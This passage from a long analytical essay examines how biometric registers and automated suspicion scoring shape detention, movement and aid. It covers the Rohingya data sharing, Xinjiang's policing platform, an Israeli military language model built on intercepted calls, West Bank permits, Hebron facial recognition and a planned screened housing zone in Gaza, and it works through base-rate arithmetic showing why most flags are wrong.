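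Former officials have alleged that Taliban fighters used biometric records to look for them, but nobody has established how many people they found that way. There is better evidence that the American military handled such records carelessly. In 2022 German security researchers bought one of its old scanners on eBay for $68. It held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

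Records can also reach a hostile government while the office that collected them is still running. In 2018 the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar's army had driven over the border. Everyone over twelve received a Smart Card linked to their biometrics and needed the card to get food, medical care and other services. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) found that Bangladesh then sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with thumbprints and other details, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people. UNHCR said it played no part in drawing up the lists, but it confirmed that the lists from 2019 onwards used data from paper versions of the records it had gathered.

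It is disputed whether the refugees consented. UNHCR maintains that staff asked each person a separate question about sharing data with Myanmar, that the vast majority agreed, and that those who refused would still have received a card. Of the 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said that nobody had asked them. One of them learned from his receipt that an official had ticked "yes" for him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered the question said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". These interviews cannot show what happened to hundreds of thousands of people, but his answer would be a problem even if UNHCR's account were entirely right, because he did not know he could refuse and still receive a card.

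By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees back, and UNHCR's monitoring had found no harm. Yet all 21 interviewees whom Myanmar had cleared for return went into hiding for fear of being sent back. One had seen his name on a list of suspected militants and thought Myanmar had cleared him in order to arrest him. The army that had expelled the refugees seized full control of Myanmar's government in February 2021 and took over the files. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reported UNHCR's reply that it had clear policies for keeping data safe. But the agency's guidelines advise against sharing individual case information with a refugee's country of origin, and it had not carried out a full impact assessment. Refugees cannot replace their fingerprints, and in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, the writer Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data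 is virtually impossible to get rid of once shared.

### What people gain from registration

The Smart Card gave valid proof of identity to people whom Myanmar had stripped of papers, and UNHCR persuaded Bangladesh to print on it that nobody should force the holder to return. Aid agencies also have sound reasons to register people. Without a list, a camp boss can collect rations for families that do not exist, and a widow he dislikes may get nothing. The UN's development goals include legal identity and birth registration for everyone by 2030, because people without papers struggle to enrol in school, inherit a house or prove that they are citizens.

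Most of these benefits do not require a central database of faces. A card can store its owner's fingerprint on a chip, and a reader can compare it with the holder's finger without consulting a database. Catching people who enrol twice does require a search across everyone. An agency can delete the prints after that search, but it will then be less able to catch duplicates among new arrivals. If it keeps the prints, it will find other uses for them, such as controlling entry to housing, as has been planned in Gaza.

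The benefits of legal identity come largely from older paper records. Breckenridge (2021), in *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, regards biometrics as an alternative to the written registration of births, marriages, deaths and land, and finds that it is displacing faulty paper systems in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. An iris scan can show that the same woman has come back, but not who her parents were or which field is hers, which she would need to show to claim anything from a later government.

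UNHCR argued that registering the Rohingya's families and villages of origin would help them return one day, because most of them had no documents to prove that they came from Myanmar. That may well be true, but the entries also carried a risk, because they gave Myanmar's army a record of which families had lived in which village.

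## Scoring people for suspicion

Officials can use a register to find the file of anyone they already have a reason to look up. Scoring software goes through every file, so it can flag people as suspicious whom no official had ever thought about.

Engineers turn the records behind a score like Mira's into features, which are facts that software can count, such as how many people in her household soldiers have ever detained. The software then applies either a rule that gives a yes or a no, such as "flag anyone who lives with a former detainee", or a statistical model that gives a probability based on patterns in past cases. With a model, somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags a person. An officer may ignore the flag, visit the person, refuse a permit or make an arrest. An arrest goes into the records, and when engineers next train the model, they use it as an example of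 what a dangerous person looks like.

Choices that look technical can decide a case. Mira's score rose because soldiers had detained her brother-in-law, though they released him without charge. If the engineers had counted convictions instead of detentions, her score would not have risen.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the territory has 1,000,000 adults and a base rate of 0.5%, meaning that 5,000 of them are real threats. Suppose also that the software is good, catching 80% of the threats and wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It then flags 4,000 threats, but also 9,950 of the other 995,000 people. Only 29% of the 13,950 people flagged are threats.

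The software wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people, but 71% of the people it flags are innocent. A soldier who hears only the first figure may conclude that a flagged woman is almost certainly guilty.

The rarer the threats, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. If only 500 of the million adults are threats, the same software flags 400 of them along with 9,995 innocent people, so only 4% of the people it flags are threats. For 95% of its flags to be correct at the original base rate, it could flag only about one innocent person in 4,700. That is hard to achieve because there are few real attackers to learn from and they try to look like everyone else.

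A flagged person in the first example is still 57 times as likely to be a threat as the average resident, so a second look could be a sensible use of an officer's time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and used entirely separate evidence, it would leave about 100 innocent people and 3,200 threats under suspicion, so 97% of the remaining flags would be right. It would also wrongly clear 800 threats. But if an official confirms every flag, seven in ten of the people he acts against are innocent.

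### What a wrongful flag costs the ruler

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost to the administering power of flagging an innocent person, and C2 the cost of missing a threat. If Mira has probability p of being a threat, flagging her costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, because the flag is a mistake only if she is innocent. Leaving her alone costs p × C2. Flagging is cheaper when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which simplifies to:

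p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the ruler thinks a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. In the example, people with a flag have a 29% chance of being threats and people without one have about a 0.1% chance, so this ruler acts only on the flags. If a missed threat is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The average resident has a 0.5% chance of being a threat, which is already above it. Even the 986,050 people without a flag include 1,000 threats, or 0.101%, which is just above the threshold. This ruler acts against everybody, so the software makes no difference. If the ruler gives no weight to wronging people, the threshold is zero, and the ruler acts against everyone who isn't certainly innocent.

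C1 is the ruler's loss from a wrongful flag, which can be very different from Mira's. For a Dutch ministry, it includes lost court cases, compensation, bad press and lost votes. Most of these losses disappear when the people wronged cannot sue or vote. The ruler still pays for cells and guards, uses officers' time, loses the work a detained welder would have done, and risks resentment that might turn an innocent family into a real threat. These losses are large enough to stop most rulers from locking everyone up, but none of them measures injustice, and automation reduces some of them, notably the officers' time. C2 falls on a particular person, because an officer who clears a man who later plants a bomb will have to explain himself, while nobody will ask him about a woman who spent a year in detention for nothing.

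The harm from a mistake also depends on what follows the flag. A ruler who cared about Mira would set a much higher threshold for detaining her than for searching her bag. If a single flag can lead to either, the software is using one threshold for both.

### The rules in Xinjiang

The best-documented system for scoring people for suspicion is in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Its residents are Chinese citizens and the region is not legally under occupation, but they cannot vote out the Communist Party officials who run it or challenge them in an independent court. From late 2016 the authorities detained up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) treats as credible.

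A subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC supplied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which helped choose whom to investigate. The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card before they fill up. Officials add more during home visits, including people's blood type and height in centimetres.

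Human Rights Watch took apart a copy of the phone app that officials use to access the platform, and found 36 "person types" singled out for special attention. They include people who have returned from abroad, have more children than the law allows, have stopped using a smartphone, have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", or seldom use their front door. Another type is someone who "knows welding and how to make explosives", so an officer who thought either skill was enough could have reported Mira for being a welder. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

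Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, it sends an officer to investigate. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the officer has to pick the reason from a menu that includes new appliances and renovation. In its account of documents leaked from Xinjiang, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists quotes an expert who described a machine-learning system that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. That description may fit the central system, which no outsider has examined, but the app shows little sign of machine learning.

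Simple rules can still put a large part of a population under suspicion. If each of the 36 types wrongly matched just 1% of innocent people, independently of the others, about 30% of innocent people would match at least one. The real types overlap, which lowers the figure, but some, such as having moved house, must match far more than 1%.

### One week in June 2017

The leaked documents, known as the China Cables, include bulletins that regional security officials sent to local police and party secretaries. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. In those seven days the platform passed on the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The bulletin also lists what local officials did with them:

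| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The officials had a column for people they could not detain yet but none for people they had checked and cleared, which suggests that they expected the checks to end in detention. Some of the people on the list had moved away, some had died and someone else was using their papers, and some were public employees or students, who were "difficult to handle". A public employee with no problem on record could settle the matter by writing a guarantee through his employer. The bulletin includes no such option for farmers. It describes people who are hard to check as "risks within risks".

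A government white paper of March 2019 put the number of terrorists arrested in all of Xinjiang since 2014 at nearly 13,000, and Chinese law defines terrorism broadly. The platform flagged almost twice as many people as suspects in one week, in one part of the region. Thirteen thousand people is about one in a thousand of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. At that base rate, even the good software in the earlier example would be right about only 7% of the people it flagged.

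A second bulletin, the committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), reports that the platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app also known as Zapya, for people who spread violent or extremist recordings. The screening found 40,557 people with "many harmful tags", about 2% of the users. The tags included being an unauthorised imam, being associated with one, and having a link to someone who had stayed abroad for a long time. The count lists only 32 people as members of terrorist organisations, and the English translation leaves unclear whether they used the app themselves or were only connected with people who did. Officials had to investigate all 40,557 individually and send anyone about whom they could not "eliminate suspicion" to "concentrated training". This puts the threshold in the formula close to zero, since people had to be cleared of suspicion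 to stay at home.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that the centres taught Mandarin and job skills, that trainees could go home regularly, and that there had been no terrorist incident in three years. Specialists who checked the documents for ICIJ judged them authentic, and the bulletins fit well with the app, which investigators obtained separately.

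A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people between 2016 and 2018, apparently after the platform had picked them out. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found that the authorities had listed terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of them, and had accused none of that tenth of violence. About four in five of that tenth were on the list because of a relative's or acquaintance's conduct. One woman, "Ms. T", was on the list because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, which the platform recorded to the second. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. One man was listed for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and some people for being "born after the 1980s". Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, analysed a similar file from Karakax county that gives the reasons for interning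 311 people, and concluded that the state was punishing normal religious practice.

### How arrests become evidence

Officers were supposed to catch the platform's mistakes. An official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the early arrests concerned people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. Then each district got a quota. Officials began to arrest drunks, people who argued with neighbours and "people who are lazy", and accused them of extremism. When the camps were full, the authorities built more. A quota lowers the threshold for arrest, because once the most likely suspects are in detention, officials have to take less likely ones to reach the same number.

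Later, the same official and his colleagues grew tired of the work and stopped looking for suspects. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had been in his fields and filled in the form when he said yes. The officials' checks were therefore a formality in both periods, though they favoured arrest in the first and leaving people alone in the second. The app also scored the officials on how well they completed their tasks, and officials from ethnic minorities risked detention themselves if they seemed disloyal.

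Every arrest then became new data. The 36 person types include people whom the authorities have already sent to "political education". Relatives of people newly detained for endangering security also count as "problematic", as do relatives of anyone with a new phone number. In Bulletin No. 14, officials ordered local forces to enter "unreliable" people into the platform, so that its sensors would give a warning when those people appeared. If police detained a man to fill a quota, his brother could therefore come under suspicion, even if neither had done anything.

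The earlier example shows how fast such a loop can grow. Suppose the ruler detains all 13,950 flagged people and records each as a confirmed threat. The base rate in the data is now 1.4%, nearly three times the true one. If each detainee has three relatives and kinship is a feature, another 41,850 people have a mark against them, though no one has done anything new. The software also appears to make no mistakes, because the records treat detention as proof and omit the 1,000 threats it missed unless they attack. To correct this, engineers would need labels that do not depend on the arrests, such as convictions by an independent court, and would need to check some people the software did not flag. In Xinjiang, administrative officials decided on detention without a prosecutor or judge, so no such labels existed.

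### Unit 8200's language model

A large language model can search people's conversations for almost anything an officer thinks to ask about, whereas a rule has to name in advance what counts as suspicious. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* and The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was training such a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Both articles came from a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

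Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed, and an intelligence officer had described it in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The army needed its own model because existing ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which are rare on the internet. Most of the calls had no intelligence value, but a security source said that even a man telling a friend he was waiting outside the school was "gold" for training.

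The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started to use it, so the uses they describe are plans and expectations. An officer would ask about a named person and get an answer drawn from many intercepted conversations. Ori Goshen, who runs an Israeli language-model company whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said such a tool could tell an officer whether two people had ever met, but warned that the answers often make no sense. A detainee would find a wrong answer of that kind harder to contest than a Xinjiang rule like the one applied to Ms. T, whose sister could at least confirm the four calls.

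Smaller language models were already in use, according to the same sources. One picks out Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking", and the army has used others to predict who might throw stones during a raid. *Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights, and the Right to Development*, by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, cites an Associated Press investigation that found the army also using Microsoft and OpenAI technology to search intercepted communications for "suspicious" speech or behaviour.

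The sources who spoke to +972 Magazine worried more about the number of arrests in the West Bank than about errors. Commanders who know no Arabic can now read translated intercepts and choose suspects themselves, and one source said that a division commander sometimes "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, is renewable, and requires no charge or trial. Because so little is required, an army that records enough of what people say will find grounds to detain nearly anyone. The army declined to answer specific questions, but said that professionals follow a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

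Later disclosures have concerned the recordings more than the model. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft (2025) hired a law firm to investigate, noting that its standard terms prohibit the storage of data from mass surveillance of civilians. In September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services after preliminary evidence supported the reports, according to Reuters (2025). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's account that the unit had already moved the calls out of a Dutch data centre, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. The army therefore seems to have kept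 the recordings, which could still be used to train a model of this kind.

### Whether scoring spares the innocent

Defenders of scoring can fairly argue that armies that know nothing about individuals tend to restrict everyone, by closing a town, imposing a curfew, or refusing permits to all men under thirty. In the base-rate example, the software wrongly flags 9,950 people, but a curfew on the whole territory would confine 995,000 innocent people. If the ruler is going to restrict people either way, using the software would spare 99% of them.

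Even Xinjiang offers some support for this. In Bulletin No. 20, the authorities narrowed nearly 1.9 million users of an app to about 40,000. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities restricted people to different degrees, from imprisonment to a ban on leaving the home district or the country, while leaving labour largely free to move as the economy required. In Mao's time the state had tied almost everyone to their place of registration, but most of those controls lapsed after 1979, so the people whom the platform confined in 2017 had mostly been free to travel a few years earlier. For them, the realistic alternative to scoring was probably that earlier freedom rather than a general lockdown.

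The number of people the ruler acts against can also grow faster than accuracy improves. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became a reason to use force more often. Arrests differ from air strikes, but the same arithmetic applies. If police arrest 1,000 people a year and 71% are innocent, they wrong 710. If better software is right half the time and the police use it to arrest 5,000, they wrong 2,500.

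Several kinds of evidence could support a claim that a scoring system is selective. If the claim is true, closures, curfews and blanket permit bans should become rarer where the software is used, ideally in comparison with similar districts that do not have it yet. The number of innocent people under restriction should fall, not only their share. Flagged people should be threats far more often than unflagged ones, by a standard that does not count the arrest itself as proof. Officers should clear a good many of the people they check, since officers who never clear anyone are almost certainly not checking. Flags should also distinguish between people of the same village or faith, because a score that mostly reflects where people live and how they pray amounts to a collective restriction.

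Xinjiang fails most of these tests. The authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65 while the platform was selecting suspects, and Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu spreadsheet was Uyghur, although about a fifth of the people in that area are not. The government's claim of three years without an attack does not show that the selection worked, because detaining a large part of the population could produce the same result without any selection. The evidence on the West Bank is thinner. The intelligence sources say that language models have significantly increased the frequency of arrests, which counts against the claim, but the army could answer that the additional detainees were dangerous. It would then have to show how many of them an independent court convicted, but administrative detainees never get a trial.

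## Deciding who may move, work and receive aid

A security flag does more harm to people who need official permission to work, travel or get food, because a single flag can block all three.

### Forbidden unless permitted

In most countries, a woman may drive to the next town unless a law or a court order stops her. Under a permit regime, the administering power forbids everyone to make the journey, then exempts people one at a time. Both systems may use the same list of suspects, but if the database goes down, only the permit regime stops everyone from travelling. Lost forms, closed offices and misspelled names can also keep an applicant from travelling, even though no official has decided anything about her.

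Israel gave Palestinians in the occupied territories a general permit to enter its territory in 1972 and cancelled it in 1991. The 1991 order was to last a year, but the authorities have renewed it every year since. In *Living Emergency* (2017), the sociologist Yael Berda, who had represented more than two hundred Palestinian workers as a lawyer, describes the permit system that replaced the general permit. In 2011 Chaim Levinson of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz counted 101 kinds of permit, including separate ones for escorting a patient in an ambulance and for escorting a patient by other means.

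When an Israeli employer applies for a worker's permit, the Civil Administration, the army branch that handles civilian affairs, checks the request against a quota and rules on age and family status. It then looks for the worker's name on lists kept by the police and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency. If the name is there, it refuses the permit, citing "security" without saying what the man did or when. Workers often learned that they were on a list only when the permit did not come through. Berda also describes agents who offered to clear a man's name if he would inform for them, and a listing that can be traded this way is a poor measure of danger.

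Berda calls the system's inefficiency effective. Several offices shared the decision, the rules kept changing, and an applicant could spend months finding out which office had refused him. This confusion kept people dependent and unsure what they were allowed to do, whether or not anyone designed it. Good software could end the confusion, but people would still depend on the offices.

A permit regime also lets the authorities refuse people for reasons unrelated to security. In 2003 the Israeli army closed the land between its separation barrier and the 1949 armistice line, so Palestinian farmers needed permits to reach their own fields there. According to army figures obtained by HaMoked, an Israeli rights group, the refusal rate for farmers rose from about a quarter in 2014 to more than 70% in 2018. Very few farmers were refused on security grounds, and most were refused for failing to meet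 some other condition.

Since 2019 residents have been able to apply for permits and check their status on a phone app, Al-Munasiq ("the coordinator"), which spares them a day in a queue. When offices closed in the spring of 2020, the army told Palestinians to check on the app whether their permits were still valid. Haaretz reported that the app asked for access to the phone's location, camera and stored files, and that its terms let the army use the information for any purpose, including security. The terms also required users to declare that they were providing the information of their own free will. The army narrowed the terms after HaMoked went to court.

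After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel suspended most of the roughly 150,000 permits that allowed West Bank Palestinians to work in Israel and the settlements. It had checked these people individually, many of them only months before. Their files did not protect them from a blanket ban, although defenders of scoring argue that individual files spare the innocent from such bans. Ministers could answer that nobody knew who might attack next, but Israeli media reported that the army and the Shin Bet themselves favoured letting many of the workers back, and that the cabinet refused.

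### At the turnstile in Hebron

About 33,000 Palestinians and several hundred settlers live in the part of Hebron that the Israeli army controls directly. Some of the Palestinians pass a checkpoint whenever they leave their street, and the army has tested its facial recognition on them.

The system's core is Wolf Pack, a database of West Bank Palestinians. Elizabeth Dwoskin (2021) reported in the Washington Post that, according to former soldiers, it held photographs, family histories, education and a security rating for virtually every resident. When soldiers on patrol photograph a passer-by with the Blue Wolf app, the phone shows a colour that indicates whether to let the person go, detain him or arrest him. Units competed for prizes, such as a night off, by taking the most pictures, which gave soldiers a reason to photograph people whether or not they suspected them.

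Red Wolf does the same work at the checkpoint without a soldier having to raise a phone. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which draws on soldiers' testimony and interviews with residents, describes how it works. When a woman enters the turnstile, a camera photographs her face before she has shown any document. Software compares the picture with the faces on file. If it finds her, the soldier's screen shows her details and a colour, and he opens the gate, questions her or holds her. If it finds no match, she is not allowed through, even if she lives fifty metres further on. The soldier can also link the new picture to her identity card so that the software will match her next time. She cannot avoid enrolment if she has to pass the checkpoint to get home.

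The best facial recognition software has achieved a miss rate of 0.15% with good photographs. At that rate, a resident who passes through a checkpoint turnstile four times a day would go unrecognised about twice a year. Glare, a headscarf or an old photograph would make this happen more often. An airport officer would look at her passport and let her through. In Hebron the rule is to turn her away, and she gets home only if the soldier is willing to override it. Settlers do not go through these turnstiles.

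The army told the Post that it carries out routine security operations as part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. It declined to discuss its capabilities, so what is known about Red Wolf comes from soldiers and residents. The claim about quality of life has some basis at the main crossings into Israel. After the army installed face-scanning gates there, workers told the American broadcaster NPR in 2019 that they got through in minutes, after years of long queues before dawn. The faster gates help people who already hold permits, but not those whose names are on the list.

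### Who would govern Gaza

The ceasefire of October 2025 left the Israeli army holding just over half of Gaza, behind a boundary called the yellow line. Nearly all of Gaza's 2.1 million residents live on the other side, in territory Hamas controls. On 17 November 2025 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which endorsed President Trump's peace plan and authorised an International Stabilization Force of foreign troops.

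The Palestinian technocratic committee is near the bottom of the structure that followed. According to the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026), it answers to a High Representative, the Bulgarian diplomat Nickolay Mladenov. An executive board made up mostly of American officials and businesspeople is above him, and Trump is at the top as chair of the Board of Peace. The main Palestinian parties accepted the committee's members, and Israel approved the list.

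*The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza* (Hassan, 2026) quotes a leaked, unsigned Board resolution dated 22 January 2026 that claims "all transitional and executive authority, emergency powers, and the administration of justice". The UN claimed almost the same powers in Kosovo, but its representative there answered to the Security Council. The Board's charter instead gives Trump control of its agenda and budget, and his Secretary of State has confirmed that the Board is not a public international organisation. The Security Council's mandate for the Board expires at the end of 2027.

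A US-led coordination centre in southern Israel, where about 200 American military personnel began work in October 2025, has done much of the planning. Responsible Statecraft's *US firms will help Israel spy on and target Gazans*, a reprint of a +972 Magazine report, cites a seating chart with a place for a representative of Maven. The American company Palantir builds Maven, which combines satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications in one searchable app for commanders. Presentations at the centre also named Dataminr, whose software monitors social media, and a US Army photograph from November 2025 shows soldiers in front of a screen running Palantir software. The companies' presence is well documented, but the report's argument that their products could map residents' links to militants and help manage who enters new housing areas is a prediction. Neither company responded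 to the reporters.

### The housing area near Rafah

In autumn 2025 American planners proposed "Alternative Safe Communities" on the Israeli side of the yellow line. Each would house about 25,000 people and have fences, cameras and patrol roads. In January 2026 the Guardian described planning documents for the first, to be built near Rafah with funding from the United Arab Emirates. Residents would have to pass a security check and register their biometrics before moving in. They would pay for goods in shekels from electronic wallets, which the planners said would keep money from reaching Hamas.

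Electronic wallets have legitimate uses in Gaza, where banknotes were so scarce during the war that traders charged commissions of up to 40% to supply them, and many people already paid by phone. The risk in the planned wallet comes from the systems around it. If it uses the same identity number as the gate and the security list, each purchase is recorded in the buyer's file, and an official who flags her can stop her buying food without sending anyone to her door. A linked wallet would let a permit regime control what people do inside a place as well as who enters it.

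The plan then shrank and stalled. Cornwell's *UAE plans compound for Palestinians in Israeli-held south Gaza, map shows* (2026) reported in February on a map of a "UAE Temporary Emirates Housing Complex". A Gazan contractor was to build it with two Egyptian firms, but Gulf Construction cited a businessman who said that Israel had not approved the plans. Politis' *Board of Peace Scales Back Gaza Recovery Plan To Rafah Pilot Project* summarises Guardian reporting that by July the Board had cut its programme for the whole of Gaza down to portable housing near Rafah. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's Board of Peace lowers ambitions as peace plan lags* (2026) reports that the Board put the cost at $150 million for about 50,000 people, which works out at $3,000 each for about 2% of Gaza's population.

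On 26 July Israel's security cabinet approved the pilot and the entry of foreign troops in principle, but it soon suspended the decision on the troops. Ravid (2026) explains in *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* that the Board had agreed a 15-point disarmament plan with Hamas, which an Israeli official said contradicted secret understandings with Washington. According to ICTJ's *Israel's 'Green Rafah' Plan Aims to Fragment Gaza, Experts Say* (2026), Israel nonetheless let infrastructure work begin in eastern Rafah in August for what the prime minister's office called an Emirati-backed temporary housing pilot.

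The cabinet voted again on 29 November 2026, under American pressure, and approved a first deployment whose only mission is to disarm Hamas. Al-Monitor's *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) notes that the mission is narrower than the Security Council's mandate. The cabinet also said that reconstruction cannot begin until Hamas has disarmed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Security Cabinet approves entry of international force to Gaza*. It is unclear whether temporary cabins count as reconstruction. Netanyahu's government may also soon lose office.

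In early December 2026, Rafah had approvals and cleared ground. Satellite images show that the Israeli army had razed homes and levelled land there, and the foreign force had a staging base on the Israeli side of the border. Vigil Consilium's *Do the bodies of Gaza's transition* (2026), from a little-known monitoring site, found no contingent, committee office or new police unit operating inside Gaza on 29 November. Three days later, Israel was still refusing the committee entry, according to Mohanna's *Gaza's shadow government draws up plans for emergency relief* (2026). There is no public evidence that any resident has moved in. Biometric scanning was still part of the plan as Hassan described it in July, but it is not publicly known whether the plan still included the wallets.

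### Who would hold the list

Israeli officials first proposed that the Shin Bet approve each entrant, mainly by checking whether the person or a relative had ties to Hamas. In July 2026 a Board official told the news agency AFP that the Palestinian committee would instead screen people and control access, with support from the foreign troops (Naharnet, *Trump's Board of Peace planning pilot 'humanitarian zone' in south Gaza*, 2026). The Israeli cabinet's version that month required individual screening for ties to Hamas. Eichner (2026), in *Cabinet approves Board of Peace entry into Gaza, starting in Rafah*, calls the procedures strict but does not identify who would carry them out.

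These accounts could all be true at once. The committee could run the gate while the decision on each applicant came from Israeli files, since a committee in Cairo has no intelligence archive of its own. The Palestinian official at the desk would then be passing on refusals he could neither explain nor change. Who really does the screening depends on whether the committee can admit someone the Shin Bet has rejected.

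The rule for excluding people matters as much as the official who applies it. Hamas has run Gaza's ministries since 2007, so hundreds of thousands of nurses, teachers and police officers have some tie to it through their jobs. If there are only 200,000 of them, each with four relatives and no overlap between families, a rule that also excludes relatives would cover a million people, nearly half the population. A narrower rule, such as membership of the armed wing, would exclude far fewer, but nobody has published the rule.

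The zone's supporters have a reasonable case. In July, the World Food Programme described conditions outside it as "brutal", with families short of water, sanitation and medicine. Disarmament talks could last for years, and a source close to the Board told The Jerusalem Post that no one had produced an alternative. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the cabinet that the plan might fail, but that Israel should not be the one to destroy it. A senior Board official promised that residents could return to Hamas-controlled Gaza whenever they liked.

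That promise depends on the Israeli army, which has shot people who crossed the yellow line. Israeli officials had earlier proposed that people should not be able to leave once admitted. Dan Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he understood why the Board wanted to show progress, but found the model "a little bit bizarre" because it invites Palestinians to move under Israeli control for their own benefit. Hassan calls the compounds in effect internment camps, and argues that they could prepare the way for emigration and that the army could treat people who stay outside as combatants. The last claim is a forecast, though the army would at least have a list of those who had registered. On the Israeli right, the minister Itamar Ben-Gvir voted against the pilot because he wants Gazans to emigrate.

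Under the plan Hassan describes, officials would also take account of vetted residents' land ownership. Most Gazans live in tents, often without their deeds, and the war has badly damaged the land archives. A family that enrolled for shelter could also be entering a property claim under rules that nobody has explained to it.

Residents have had little part in this. Rami Abdel-Aal, whose home in Rafah was destroyed in the war, asked in an interview with Michigan Public (2026) whether the planners had consulted "a single person in Gaza", and said that people wanted to rebuild for themselves. Others are less hostile, and *Palestinians divided over planned 'humanitarian city' in Rafah* (Mohanna, 2026) found opinion split. According to Madhyamam, members of the committee itself warned that concentrating aid in one zone could leave most displaced people without enough.

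### Papers in occupied Ukraine

In the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies, residents need a Russian passport for ordinary life. After declaring four regions annexed in 2022, Russia treated their residents as its citizens unless they formally declined. A decree of April 2023 classed those who had not taken Russian papers by July 2024 as foreigners, whom the authorities could deport. Another decree, in March 2025, required Ukrainians without legal status to regularise it or leave by 10 September that year.

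People face daily pressure to get Russian documents because they generally need them for pensions, formal jobs and re-registering a house, and need Russian health insurance for routine medical care. *Coercion and Control* (2024), by Physicians for Human Rights, documented cases in which hospitals refused to treat patients without a Russian passport, and described officials taking citizenship applications inside hospitals. The technology is ordinary, with clerks asking for documents and hospitals needing a policy number for each patient to recover their costs from an insurance fund. A sympathetic doctor can treat someone off the books for a while, but has to find a way to get the drugs.

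In March 2025 Russia's interior minister reported that 3.5 million residents of the annexed regions had received passports. Moscow says this gives people access to the benefits of citizenship, and some residents did want it. But a man who accepts a passport to get insulin for his mother also becomes liable to conscription into an army that is fighting his own country. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to compel protected persons to serve in its forces. The Hague Regulations forbid it to make inhabitants swear allegiance, and new Russian citizens take an oath. The reported total does not distinguish people who wanted to be Russian from people who accepted a passport to get medical care.

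### What enrolment proves

Mira, the welder, enrols if she expects to live better by enrolling than by staying out. The administering power can bring that about by improving life for those who enrol, for example with a warm cabin and a clinic, or by worsening life for those who don't, for example by letting the clinic outside close. Enrolment rises in both cases, so a high rate shows only that people expected to live better enrolled than not.

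The Board hopes to improve living conditions in a zone near Rafah, while Israel largely controls conditions in the rest of Gaza because it decides what aid enters. Israel's cabinet maintains that it is addressing civilians' needs, including sanitation and preparations for winter. If aid outside the zone improved and people still moved in, their choice would be good evidence that they wanted what the zone offered. If supplies outside fell while the cabins were being built, full occupancy would be very weak evidence of this, even if every resident had signed a form, which could not waive their rights anyway.

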